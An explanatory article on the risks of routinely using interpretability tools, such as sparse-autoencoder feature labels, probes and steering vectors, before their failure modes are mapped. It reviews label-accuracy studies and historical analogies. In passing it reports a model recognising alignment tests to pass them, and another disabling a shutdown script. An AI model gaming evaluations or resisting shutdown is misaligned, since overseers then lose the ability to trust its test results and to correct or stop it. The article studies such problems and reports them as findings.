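# Risks of making interpretability tools routine before their failure modes are known

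## The tools, and what it means to use one routinely

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs by examining the model's internal workings. Its tools read or alter a model's internal states and return something a person can use, such as a chart, a number or a short description in English. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the early work as largely manual, with researchers inspecting individual units of a network and reporting what they saw. Packaged software now does much of this work. Anyone with a browser can look up machine-written descriptions of many model components, and a script can fetch them with no person involved.

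People can start using such a tool routinely before anyone has worked out its failure modes, the specific, repeatable ways it gives wrong or misleading output. Some failures are artifacts, patterns in the output that come from the tool or the data and have no counterpart in the model under study. A researcher who built the tool usually has some idea of where it goes wrong, but a product engineer who installed it last week probably does not. When a script passes the output along, no one examines it.

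### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations, which contain whatever information the later layers use. Activations are hard to interpret because a single position in the list, or unit, seldom matches anything a person could name. One unit may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. Many researchers therefore hypothesize that concepts correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A feature is a direction or unit that someone takes to represent one concept, though it may not actually do so.

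One popular way to look for features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. Write h for the activations at one token. The encoder turns h into a longer list, z:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

Training sets the values in the matrix W_in and the vector b_in, and σ is a function that turns negative or weak values into zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

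ĥ = W_out z

Each column of the matrix W_out is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the strengths, and so penalises using many features at once. The builder picks the constant λ, which sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. Builders would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Training can lower the sum of strengths without any gain in sparsity, by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long, so builders usually fix the length of each direction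 at one. The penalty also shrinks the strength of features that are clearly present. Newer variants avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths, or by using a separate threshold for each feature.

The builder ends up with a dictionary of numbered directions without names. One such dictionary, for layer 9 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, holds 131,072 features. An average of 121 are active at once, according to the dictionary's entry on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts interpretability data.

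### How a feature gets its label

No team can name that many directions by hand, so researchers use other language models to write descriptions, called auto-generated labels. Delphi, an open-source package from the research group EleutherAI, is a good example because its makers published each step. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) start by running 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a general text corpus, through the model under study and recording where each feature fires. The choice of corpus limits which features can get a label. In a Gemma dictionary of 131,072 features, 15% never fired on that text and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the researchers switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%.

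The label also depends on the choice of examples. The explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues expected this to produce poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text. The mix of snippets that activate the feature strongly and weakly matters even more than their length. For one feature, when the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that shields or separates one thing from another. When it saw examples from the whole range of strengths, its label included buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The second label did far better on the tests described below, which suggests that the feature tracks the letters "buff" at least as much as any idea of protection.

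The wider sample produces better labels on average, but for another feature it did much worse. The strongest examples led the explainer to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both of Delphi's main tests, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54 and 0.57. A user who labels a whole dictionary picks one sampling rule for all of it, so some features will get worse labels whichever rule they pick.

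The explainer in this pipeline is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It receives the snippets, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and instructions to describe briefly what the snippets have in common. It may skip uninformative examples but must not list possible interpretations, so the label is likely to be one tidy phrase even when the examples are a jumble. The researchers estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

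The last step is to score the label. An autointerpretability score measures how well a second language model, the scorer, can predict from the label alone where the feature fires. In an older method, simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Delphi's two main scores, detection and fuzzing, take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer gets the label and five shuffled snippets, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each snippet according to whether the feature should fire anywhere in it. In fuzzing, each snippet has certain tokens between markers, and the scorer classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label.

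In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI described the samples used in an early version of these tests. Detection used 50 snippets that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 20 random snippets that do not. Fuzzing used 70 activating snippets, seven from each tenth. Five of every seven had markers around the right tokens, and the other two had markers around randomly chosen tokens that did not activate the feature. On either test, a scorer that always answered 1 (true) would be right in 50 cases out of 70, or 71%. To correct for this, the group used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the true cases and the false ones. A scorer that gets 45 of the 50 true cases and 14 of the 20 false ones right scores (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80, and one that always answers 1 scores 0.50. For the later paper, Paulo and colleagues used 100 cases of each kind,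 so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

The baseline is therefore about one half. Labels assigned to features at random got a median score of 0.51 on both tests. Real labels got medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, and the middle half of their fuzzing scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

The difficulty of the test depends on the false cases. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random text seldom contains "stop", so the scorer rarely makes a mistake and the label passes. Paulo and colleagues concede that random snippets cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in one setting. The two tests can also disagree. One Gemma feature, which the explainer described as verbs linking a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.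 The scorer could recognise a linking verb when "is" was marked, but without the markers it could not pick out the right sentences, presumably because nearly every sentence has such a verb. The researchers recommend using more than one score wherever possible.

### What a reader of the finished page can see

The label then goes onto a feature dashboard, a page that shows the texts that activate one feature, the feature's effect on the model's output words and usually a label. Anthropic released the first dashboards of this kind, and Callum McDougall reproduced them in software called SAE Vis. Neuronpedia built its own dashboards on SAE Vis, according to its 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

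Feature 20156 in the Gemma dictionary concerns the word "dashboard". Neuronpedia lists the output words that the feature makes more likely, and the top ten are all variants or fragments of that word. The feature also has two labels. The one from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ties it to dashboard interfaces and related components in code, while the one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is just "dashboard". The first label implies that the feature would not fire on a car's dashboard, and the second leaves this open. The table shows how much of each label's history a visitor can recover from the page.

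| Choice | What Paulo and colleagues used | What the page for feature 20156 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 | The uncopyrighted part of the Pile, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens |
| Number and strength of examples | 40 snippets, from across the range of strengths | Nothing |
| Prompt | Printed in full in the paper | Only the name of the recipe |
| Explainer model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both explainers' names |
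| Score | Detection and fuzzing, among others | Nothing |

This is better than a bare label, and a visitor who looks further can find out more. Neuronpedia's page *np_acts-logits-general* describes the recipe behind the one-word label. It gives the window of text as 24 tokens around the strongest activation and explains that the recipe relies more on a clever explainer than on detailed instructions. Other pages give less detail. For a "dashboard" feature in a Llama model, Neuronpedia lists the corpus only as "Various". Scores are patchy too, since an older page of Neuronpedia documentation mentions them for only some labels.

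The site lets visitors check a label by typing in a sentence, such as one about cars, and seeing whether the feature fires. This takes a minute, and it is the step people are most likely to skip once they have copied the label into a spreadsheet.

### Four more tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception or harmful intent. The training activations come from texts that people have already labeled, for example as honest or dishonest answers. The trained probe uses the activations h from a new text to compute a score, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned in training and g converts the sum to a probability. If a probe does well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain information about the property, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the model uses that information.

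A steering vector is a direction that a user adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Users usually compute it from two sets of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers, by subtracting the average activations for the second set from the average for the first. While the model runs, the user replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α its strength. In this example, a positive α makes the model refuse more often and a negative α makes it refuse less often. The user has to choose the layer, the token positions and α, and these settings don't appear in the resulting text.

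Circuit tracing methods are meant to show which internal parts of a model produced an output, and in what order. The 2025 Circuit Tracer method, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail, takes a single prompt as input. It replaces each layer's feed-forward block, which transforms each token's activations separately, with a stand-in built from sparse features. It also holds fixed the attention patterns that determine which tokens draw on which others. For each pair of active features, it then computes the earlier feature's direct influence on the later one. This is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by how well its effect on the activations lines up with the direction that activates the later feature, summed over the layers in between. The output is an attribution graph with features as nodes and influences as arrows. The raw graph is too large to read, so a person or a rule must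 prune it, and labelling pipelines like the one above name the nodes.

An activation-to-text tool is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. To build its training data, LatentQA, one of the systems in the survey, gives the target model an instruction, such as to evoke a sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and saves the activations. It pairs these with a question about how the assistant is behaving and the correct answer, both from another language model. Once the tool has trained on enough examples, a user can enter a new activation with their own question and get back a sentence or two. Unlike a probe, which returns one number for one property chosen beforehand, this kind of tool accepts almost any question.

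### Routinization

A research method becomes routine when users run it as a standard step without re-examining its assumptions. This has happened to most laboratory methods that proved useful, and it need not do any harm. The shift consists of three smaller changes, and Delphi and Neuronpedia show signs of all three.

When people use a tool routinely, its default settings tend to replace their own choices. EleutherAI's documentation page for the Delphi package, *Automated Interpretability*, starts new users off with a single command that runs the whole pipeline. By default, the pipeline takes the first 10 million tokens of a different corpus from the one in the paper and uses a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The sample command requests only the detection score, despite the researchers' advice to use several scores. Users can change all of these settings, but someone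 who has never heard about the feature that fires on both buffers and Buffy has little reason to change the sampling rule.

Interpretability tools are no longer used mainly by the people who made them. EleutherAI's page says its scripts "should allow anyone to start generating and scoring explanations" for whichever SAE interests them. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises free tools that need "no setup and no GPU", the expensive processor such models run on. The site's staff add new methods as research groups release them, so that anyone can use them right away. The same menu offers steering, circuit tracing and a tool that translates activations into English. As a result, only a small minority of the people running a method know how it fails, and the sooner a method is hosted after publication, the less anyone knows about its failures.

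In routine use, a tool's output becomes the input to another step. Visitors to Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million features and vectors by the meaning of their labels, so a feature with a wrong label appears in the wrong searches and is missing from the right ones. The captions on an attribution graph are also labels, and anyone who reads the graph as an account of the model's reasoning is relying on them. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer with a systematic error repeats it across every feature it labels. Human labellers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

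Routine use of an interpretability tool is premature when people act on its output unchecked, the tool has serious failures that the output does not reveal, and an error would change a decision that matters. All three conditions are needed, because without any one of them the danger goes away. If somebody tests the output against independent evidence, hidden failures come to light. If failures are obvious, as when a program crashes or prints nonsense, users don't need a separate test. If no important decision depends on the result, a mistake does little harm.

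The second question is the hardest to answer because it concerns a tool's failures, and perhaps nobody has looked for them. If a tool is untested, a lack of known failures doesn't justify answering no. The other two questions concern how the tool is used rather than the tool itself, so the verdict on the same software can differ between offices.

Suppose a company runs a customer chatbot, and an engineer who has never trained an SAE sets up a nightly job. For each conversation, the job finds the most active feature, looks up its label, and files the conversation in a folder with that name so that the support team can browse by topic. Nobody checks the labels. Some of them are wrong, and the wrong ones look just like the right ones. The job meets the first two conditions but not the third. It is a little sloppy but does no damage, because an employee who finds a complaint about a late parcel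 under "gardening" moves it.

A few months later the company's safety reviewers, short of time, start using the folders to decide which conversations to read, and they skip the one labeled "cooking". The explainer chose that label because the feature's strongest examples were all recipes, but the feature fires on step-by-step instructions for mixing things. A customer's questions about making a toxic gas at home go into the folder, and no reviewer opens it. The software hasn't changed, but the answers to all three questions are now yes.

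## Arguments for and against using a tool before its errors are known

The company in that example could have tested its labels before it let the safety reviewers rely on the folders, but testing takes time and might not have found the problem. Sociologists and philosophers of science have long studied how people come to trust instruments, and their work helps explain why such tests are easy to skip and hard to do well.

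### Black boxes

Scientists constantly rely on things they have never checked. In *Science in Action*, the French sociologist Latour (1987) describes John Whittaker, a computer scientist who was writing programs in Paris in 1985 to draw DNA in three dimensions. Whittaker took for granted the double-helix shape of DNA and his Data General computer, but both had once been in doubt. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick didn't know whether the molecule had two strands or three. In 1980, dozens of engineers in Massachusetts were struggling to keep the computer's prototype running for more than a few seconds.

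Latour calls such things black boxes, a term he borrowed from cyberneticians, who draw a box in place of machinery too complex to follow and attend only to what goes in and what comes out. He does not treat this as a vice. Whittaker took little risk in trusting the helix, and because other people had already fought over it, he could concentrate on comparing DNA sequences. The web page *Black boxing* quotes Latour's later description of the drawback: "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". From the outside, a box that experts argued over for years looks the same as one that nobody examined.

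Watson himself ran into a box of the second kind. While working out how the four bases of DNA fit together, he copied their shapes from textbooks and found that each base paired neatly with another of the same type. He wrote a triumphant letter to his boss. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, then objected that the textbooks had two of the shapes wrong. Watson replied that several books agreed. According to Donohue, organic chemists had for years favored those forms on very thin evidence, so the agreement showed only that the textbook writers shared a habit. Watson later admitted that without Donohue in the office he might have kept working on the wrong structure.

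Auto-generated labels can give the same false reassurance. If a hundred users look up a feature and read the same description, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the single run that produced the description.

### Checking an instrument without a better one

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which examining the instruments didn't settle whether they worked. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Other groups built their own detectors, and most saw nothing. A good detector would find the waves if there were any to find, but physicists disagreed about whether there were any. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress. People judge an instrument by whether its results are right, but they judge whether the results are right by whether a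 good instrument produced them.

The regress does not arise with every new device. Collins had also followed scientists who were trying to build copies of a new type of laser, and they had no such trouble because everyone agreed that a working laser would vaporise concrete. Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history of experiments, argued that Weber's critics had sound reasons for rejecting his results. They had found a mistake in his data analysis and shown that their own detectors responded to artificial pulses. Collins answered that a test with artificial pulses is informative about gravitational waves only if the waves resemble the pulses.

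Temperature posed a similar problem. To confirm that mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter seems to need a thermometer that already works. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how experimenters dealt with this. They started from sensations of hot and cold, which they used to judge simple devices that showed only whether something had become warmer. They then trusted the devices over their own skin when the two disagreed. Numbered scales came later. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with others of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, and he reached this conclusion without knowing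 the true temperature of anything or having a settled theory of heat.

This history supports both sides of the argument over early use. People used thermometers long before anyone had validated them, and much of what they learned came from that use. But Regnault made his discovery because he compared instruments, while others only took readings from them. His test also works for interpretability tools. If a second explainer or a different sampling rule produces a different label for the same feature, at least one of the labels is wrong or incomplete, and a user can find this out without knowing what the feature represents.

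Unlike Weber's critics, AI researchers can also build a system whose contents they already know and test the tool on it. One kind is a null model, such as a network with random weights, which lacks the mechanism they are looking for. If a tool reports that mechanism there, the report is an artifact. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden goal and ask auditors to find it. Collins's warning about artificial pulses still applies, since a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

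### Four ways an explanation can be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scan study in which standard software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researchers behind it propose that interpretability should follow the rules of statistical inference. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, and they judge it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions, such as what the network would output if someone forced one activation to a given value. The error of an explanation e is an average over those questions:

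L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures the gap between two answers. The analyst chooses the questions, the measure D and the class of explanations to consider, such as all linear probes or all subsets of a network's parts. The researchers use this setup to distinguish four types of failure.

Estimation error occurs when a result depends on chance or on incidental choices, such as the random seed or the sample of text. It also occurs when an analyst runs many tests without correcting for their number. For example, if an analyst checks 1,000 features for a link with sentiment and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass even if no feature is related to sentiment.

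A method is misspecified when even the best explanation in its chosen class fits badly. An SAE assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that SAEs and related methods leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Some of that error comes from limited dictionary size, since larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones miss. But if part of a model's computation can't be described as sums of a few directions, a dictionary of any size will miss it.

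A measurement and a claim are mismatched when a researcher measures one quantity but makes a claim about another. For example, a researcher trains a probe that can tell nouns from verbs, and reports that the network works out parts of speech. But much of the information the probe picks up is already in the input words, and it even survives a pass through layers with random weights.

The fourth type, non-identifiability, means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node would be enough on its own. The standard test of whether a set of nodes is the circuit that produces this behavior is to set every other node to 0 and see whether the output still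 matches the full network's.

| Candidate circuit | Matches the network on ordinary inputs? | Prediction when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Prediction when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No, wrong whenever X = 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| A only | Yes | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | Yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| A and B | Yes | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only node A, the circuit with only node B and the circuit with both nodes all have zero error. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, but there is no principled way to choose between A and B because they are interchangeable. Testing more ordinary inputs would not help. The researcher can distinguish the candidates only by forcing one node to 1 while the input is 0. The true output is then 1, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts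 this whichever node is forced.

In a network this small, it is easy to see which interventions to try, but in a large one a backup pathway may matter only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Probes and SAEs are ambiguous in a different way, because many classifiers fit the same training examples equally well and then disagree on new text. Researchers usually address this by restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be.

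Of the four failures, more data helps only with estimation error. A larger sample reduces the differences between runs, but an analyst who tests thousands of features also needs a stricter threshold. The other three failures remain even with unlimited data, because L(e) is already an average over every question in the set, as if the sample were infinite. Fixing misspecification requires a different class of explanations, and fixing a mismatch requires either a more modest claim or a null model to compare against. For non-identifiability, the researchers recommend reporting every explanation that survives the test. If a packaged tool returns only one circuit, its user can't tell that another would have scored just as well.

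### The case for early use

Google DeepMind's team has made perhaps the best-known case for using imperfect tools now. In its post, the team explains that completely reverse-engineering networks is no longer its main aim. It now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose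 to roughly 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but without the vector they would have had only the 0% result.

The example is strong, but the team notes that the vector might contain some concept related to misbehavior, in which case it would have caused the behavior it seemed to uncover. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The result therefore depended on which vector the researchers used, and they had to experiment to understand it. Someone who downloaded a ready-made vector and ran it once might have got a different answer.

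A second argument is that people find a tool's failures by using it. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. After the first six months, it felt it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing them on specific tasks. The team had expected probes built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar text, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team cut back its SAE research because of these results.

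Waiting is also risky, and the wait might never end. The team thinks there is a substantial chance of human-level AI within two to five years, so a method that is ready in ten may come too late. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. If he is right, people who waited to understand models fully before using interpretability tools would never use them. This is a good argument against waiting for complete understanding, but a weaker one against finding the errors of a particular tool first, which is a much smaller job and is comparable to what Regnault did for mercury thermometers.

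Early use has also helped outside safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, lists cases in which interpretability led to better models. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's outputs back to its inputs to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time. In a case like this, researchers can test the result by measuring the new classifier's accuracy. A misleading picture of the old network would have wasted some work, but everyone would have seen the new classifier's poor score.

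### Objections to the case

Even if a flawed interpretability tool is better than none, the usual alternative is a simpler tool. In an example from a Google DeepMind post, the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Without examining activations, the team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. After the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied.

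Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had made the point about comparisons in *EIS XIII* (2024), a response to a large SAE study by Anthropic. He praised its experiments but objected that it relied on hand-picked examples and did not test SAEs against the many other ways to change a model's behavior. He also thought the publicity had helped to produce at least one policy memo that dismissed safety concerns because interpretability was supposedly solved. In the comments, one reader traced the claim to letters that the venture capital firm a16z had sent to the UK Parliament and to President Biden. Others blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained. Casper largely accepted this but still thought that sweeping claims about "interpretable features" had contributed. If he is right, premature confidence in a tool can mislead people who never use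 it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the pragmatic position. It argues that interpretability work faces two separate tests, whether researchers learned something true about the model and whether a chosen metric improved. The blogger worries that once funding and attention follow the metric, nobody will check whether researchers learned something true. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. By Anthropic's own account, the tool can describe structure that isn't in the activations, which is a serious flaw if someone uses it to monitor what a model is thinking.

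Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. It recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatic outlook but adds that a usefulness score, like any other result, needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the DeepMind post, goes further and defends full understanding as a goal, partly because such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

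### When it pays to wait

An invented calculation illustrates how these considerations trade off. Neither the formula nor the numbers come from the works above. Suppose people could use a tool N times. A right answer brings benefit b and a wrong one does harm h. The tool is wrong at a rate e₀ today, and at a lower rate e₁ once someone has mapped its failures, because users then know when to ignore it. Mapping takes effort valued at M, and users forgo d of the N uses while it is done.

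A use today is worth (1 − e₀)b − e₀h on average, so N uses are worth N times that. If users wait, they get only N − d uses, each worth (1 − e₁)b − e₁h, and somebody pays M. Subtracting one total from the other shows that mapping first wins when

(N − d)(e₀ − e₁)(b + h) > d[(1 − e₀)b − e₀h] + M

The left side is the gain from fewer errors in the remaining uses. The right side is the value of the lost uses plus the cost of the mapping. Suppose N = 1,000, d = 200, e₀ = 0.1, e₁ = 0.05, b = 1 and M = 0.

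| Harm of a wrong answer (h) | Gain from fewer errors | Value lost to the delay | Total if used now | Total if mapped first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 | 800 | 720 |
| 5 | 240 | 80 | 400 | 560 |

Whether it is better to start now or wait depends on h, the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right one does. With these numbers, starting now is better when h is below about 2.3, and waiting is better when it is higher. Above h = 9, using the tool before its errors are known does more harm than good on average, so even having no tool would be better. A flawed tool is therefore better than none for sorting customer complaints, but may not be for deciding which conversations a safety reviewer reads.

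The testing effort M can be small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several of its null tests take no more than a single run of the network. An analyst runs the same tool on B null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1, so 20 null models can bring it as low as 1/21, just under 0.05. Such a test will catch many artifacts, but it will not decide between two circuits that score equally well.

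Many users can benefit from one study that maps a tool's errors, even if the study is expensive. Suppose the study costs 500 and five companies each face the case with h = 5. Each would gain 160 from waiting for the results, so none will pay for the study alone, although together they would gain 800. Left to themselves, all five will probably use the tool before its errors are mapped.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but people who use the same defaults tend to make the same errors. If 1,000 users make independent mistakes at a rate of 10%, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the others may notice. If they all depend on one label from one pipeline, there is a 90% chance that everyone is right and a 10% chance that everyone is wrong. With h = 5 the average is still 400, but the outcome is either a likely gain of 1,000 or a less likely loss of 5,000. When everyone is wrong together,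 nobody is left to disagree, just as nobody disagreed with Watson before Donohue spoke up. For decisions where one large failure is much worse than many small ones, this is a reason to wait longer than the formula implies, or at least to have different teams use different tools.

The calculation also omits a benefit of early use, which is that using the tool can itself lower e₀. Suppose users start now and learn as much from their first 200 uses as they would have from a mapping study. Then with h = 5 they get 200 uses worth 0.4 each and 800 worth 0.7 each, for a total of 640, compared with 560 from waiting. This is the best argument for early use, but it depends on users finding out when the tool was wrong. Google DeepMind's team learned from its SAE probes because it had text with known answers to score them against. At the company with the chatbot, no reviewer ever opened the folder labeled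 "cooking", so the company would have learned nothing about that label from further use.

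## Tests of feature labels and dashboards

Researchers can check labels from a public dictionary for errors without waiting for everyday use to expose them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results show how often labels fail and whether a reader can tell from the dashboard that a label is wrong.

### Labels that do not fit their features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's published work on features with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels generated by OpenAI's o4-mini.

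Some labels described their features well. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese. It fires more strongly the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. Labels about regret, hypothetical phrases and lists also matched what the researchers saw.

In layer 29, a feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature while the model continued a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fires on a photographer's exposure settings.

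Labels alone are not enough to tell the good coffee feature from the bad one. The researchers found more than 150 features across the 32 layers whose labels mention coffee. Three of them have identical labels but respond to different parts of the same text. For the five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label ("WiFi", for example, for cafés and coffee culture) and tested all five features on all five lists. After rescaling, only the café feature responded most strongly to its own list. One of the others, labeled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

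The oddest case is a feature whose label refers to climate change and its impacts, but which fires on 96.67% of all tokens. A script that sorted documents by whether this feature fired would file nearly all of them under climate change. The explainer was presumably given a few snippets that happened to share a topic, with no indication that the feature also fires on almost any other text.

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples, so their work gives no error rate. They argue that a few failures this easy to find are enough to raise concern about using the method where safety is at stake.

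Parkhamchuk and Payne, participants in the Fall 2025 round of the SPAR research program, used Delphi to label a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and checked the first 50 labels by hand. A good label had to account for most of the feature's activations, take no more than two sentences, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention the feature's effect on the model's output if there was an obvious one. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion.

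| What was wrong with the label | Number out of 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that miss a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature concerns the output | 7 | Describes preceding text for a feature that anticipates a next word about applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
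| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, where 14 would do |

The 38% is a strict count, since only two of the labels were plainly false. It is also imprecise, because with 50 features the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 52%. The seven output failures are worrying despite their small number, because Delphi doesn't use the words a feature makes more likely and will therefore go wrong on this kind of feature every time. Parkhamchuk and Payne classed about 15% of the features they examined as this kind. A person on Neuronpedia can spot the problem because the page lists the words a feature makes more likely next to its label, but a script that fetches only the label will miss it.

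### Why careful labels get low scores

The autointerpretability score is supposed to catch bad labels. To test whether it does, Parkhamchuk and Payne had experienced interpretability researchers write labels for 27 of the features. The researchers could enter their own test sentences and steer the model, and they wrote their labels to meet the five criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored both the human labels and Delphi's.

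| Test | Human labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% |

The human labels scored highest for one of the 27 features. An AI agent with similar tools got 80.9% on detection, also well above the humans. The gap nearly disappears on the embedding test, in which software compares the label with each snippet by similarity of meaning, without a language model as judge. The human labels were therefore about the right subject, but they scored lower when a language model had to apply them as a yes-or-no rule.

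For example, Feature 1 fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's label mentions only "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label gives all three phrases and specifies which word in each one activates the feature, but it scored 59%. Anyone who knew the feature would prefer the human label because it is more complete.

The test does not reward the added detail, because random snippets seldom reveal that a label is too crude, as EleutherAI's "stop" example showed. The detail can still lower the score, because the scorer may misapply each added condition. If half the snippets are real cases, a scorer that rejected all the random ones and accepted only 18% of the real ones would score 59%.

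Labels that describe a feature's output are also at a disadvantage in scoring, because knowing which words a feature makes likely next doesn't help the scorer much in judging where it fires. For feature 11, which anticipates words related to applications, the human label identified the cause and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the wrong thing and scored 85.5%.

Careful labelers also try to cover weak activations, which make up more than 98% of a typical feature's activations and are much noisier than the strong ones people mostly see at first. A label that accounts for weak activations needs qualifications, which the scorer handles badly.

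The human labels may also have been worse than their writers believed. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote the criteria and also judged by them. The human label for feature 7 scored 30.5% on detection, far below chance, although it had held up when people tested it by hand. Perhaps their test sentences didn't resemble the corpus. With 27 features and one small model as scorer, the study can't show how often the test is at fault, but the "so far" case is hard to explain unless the test was at fault.

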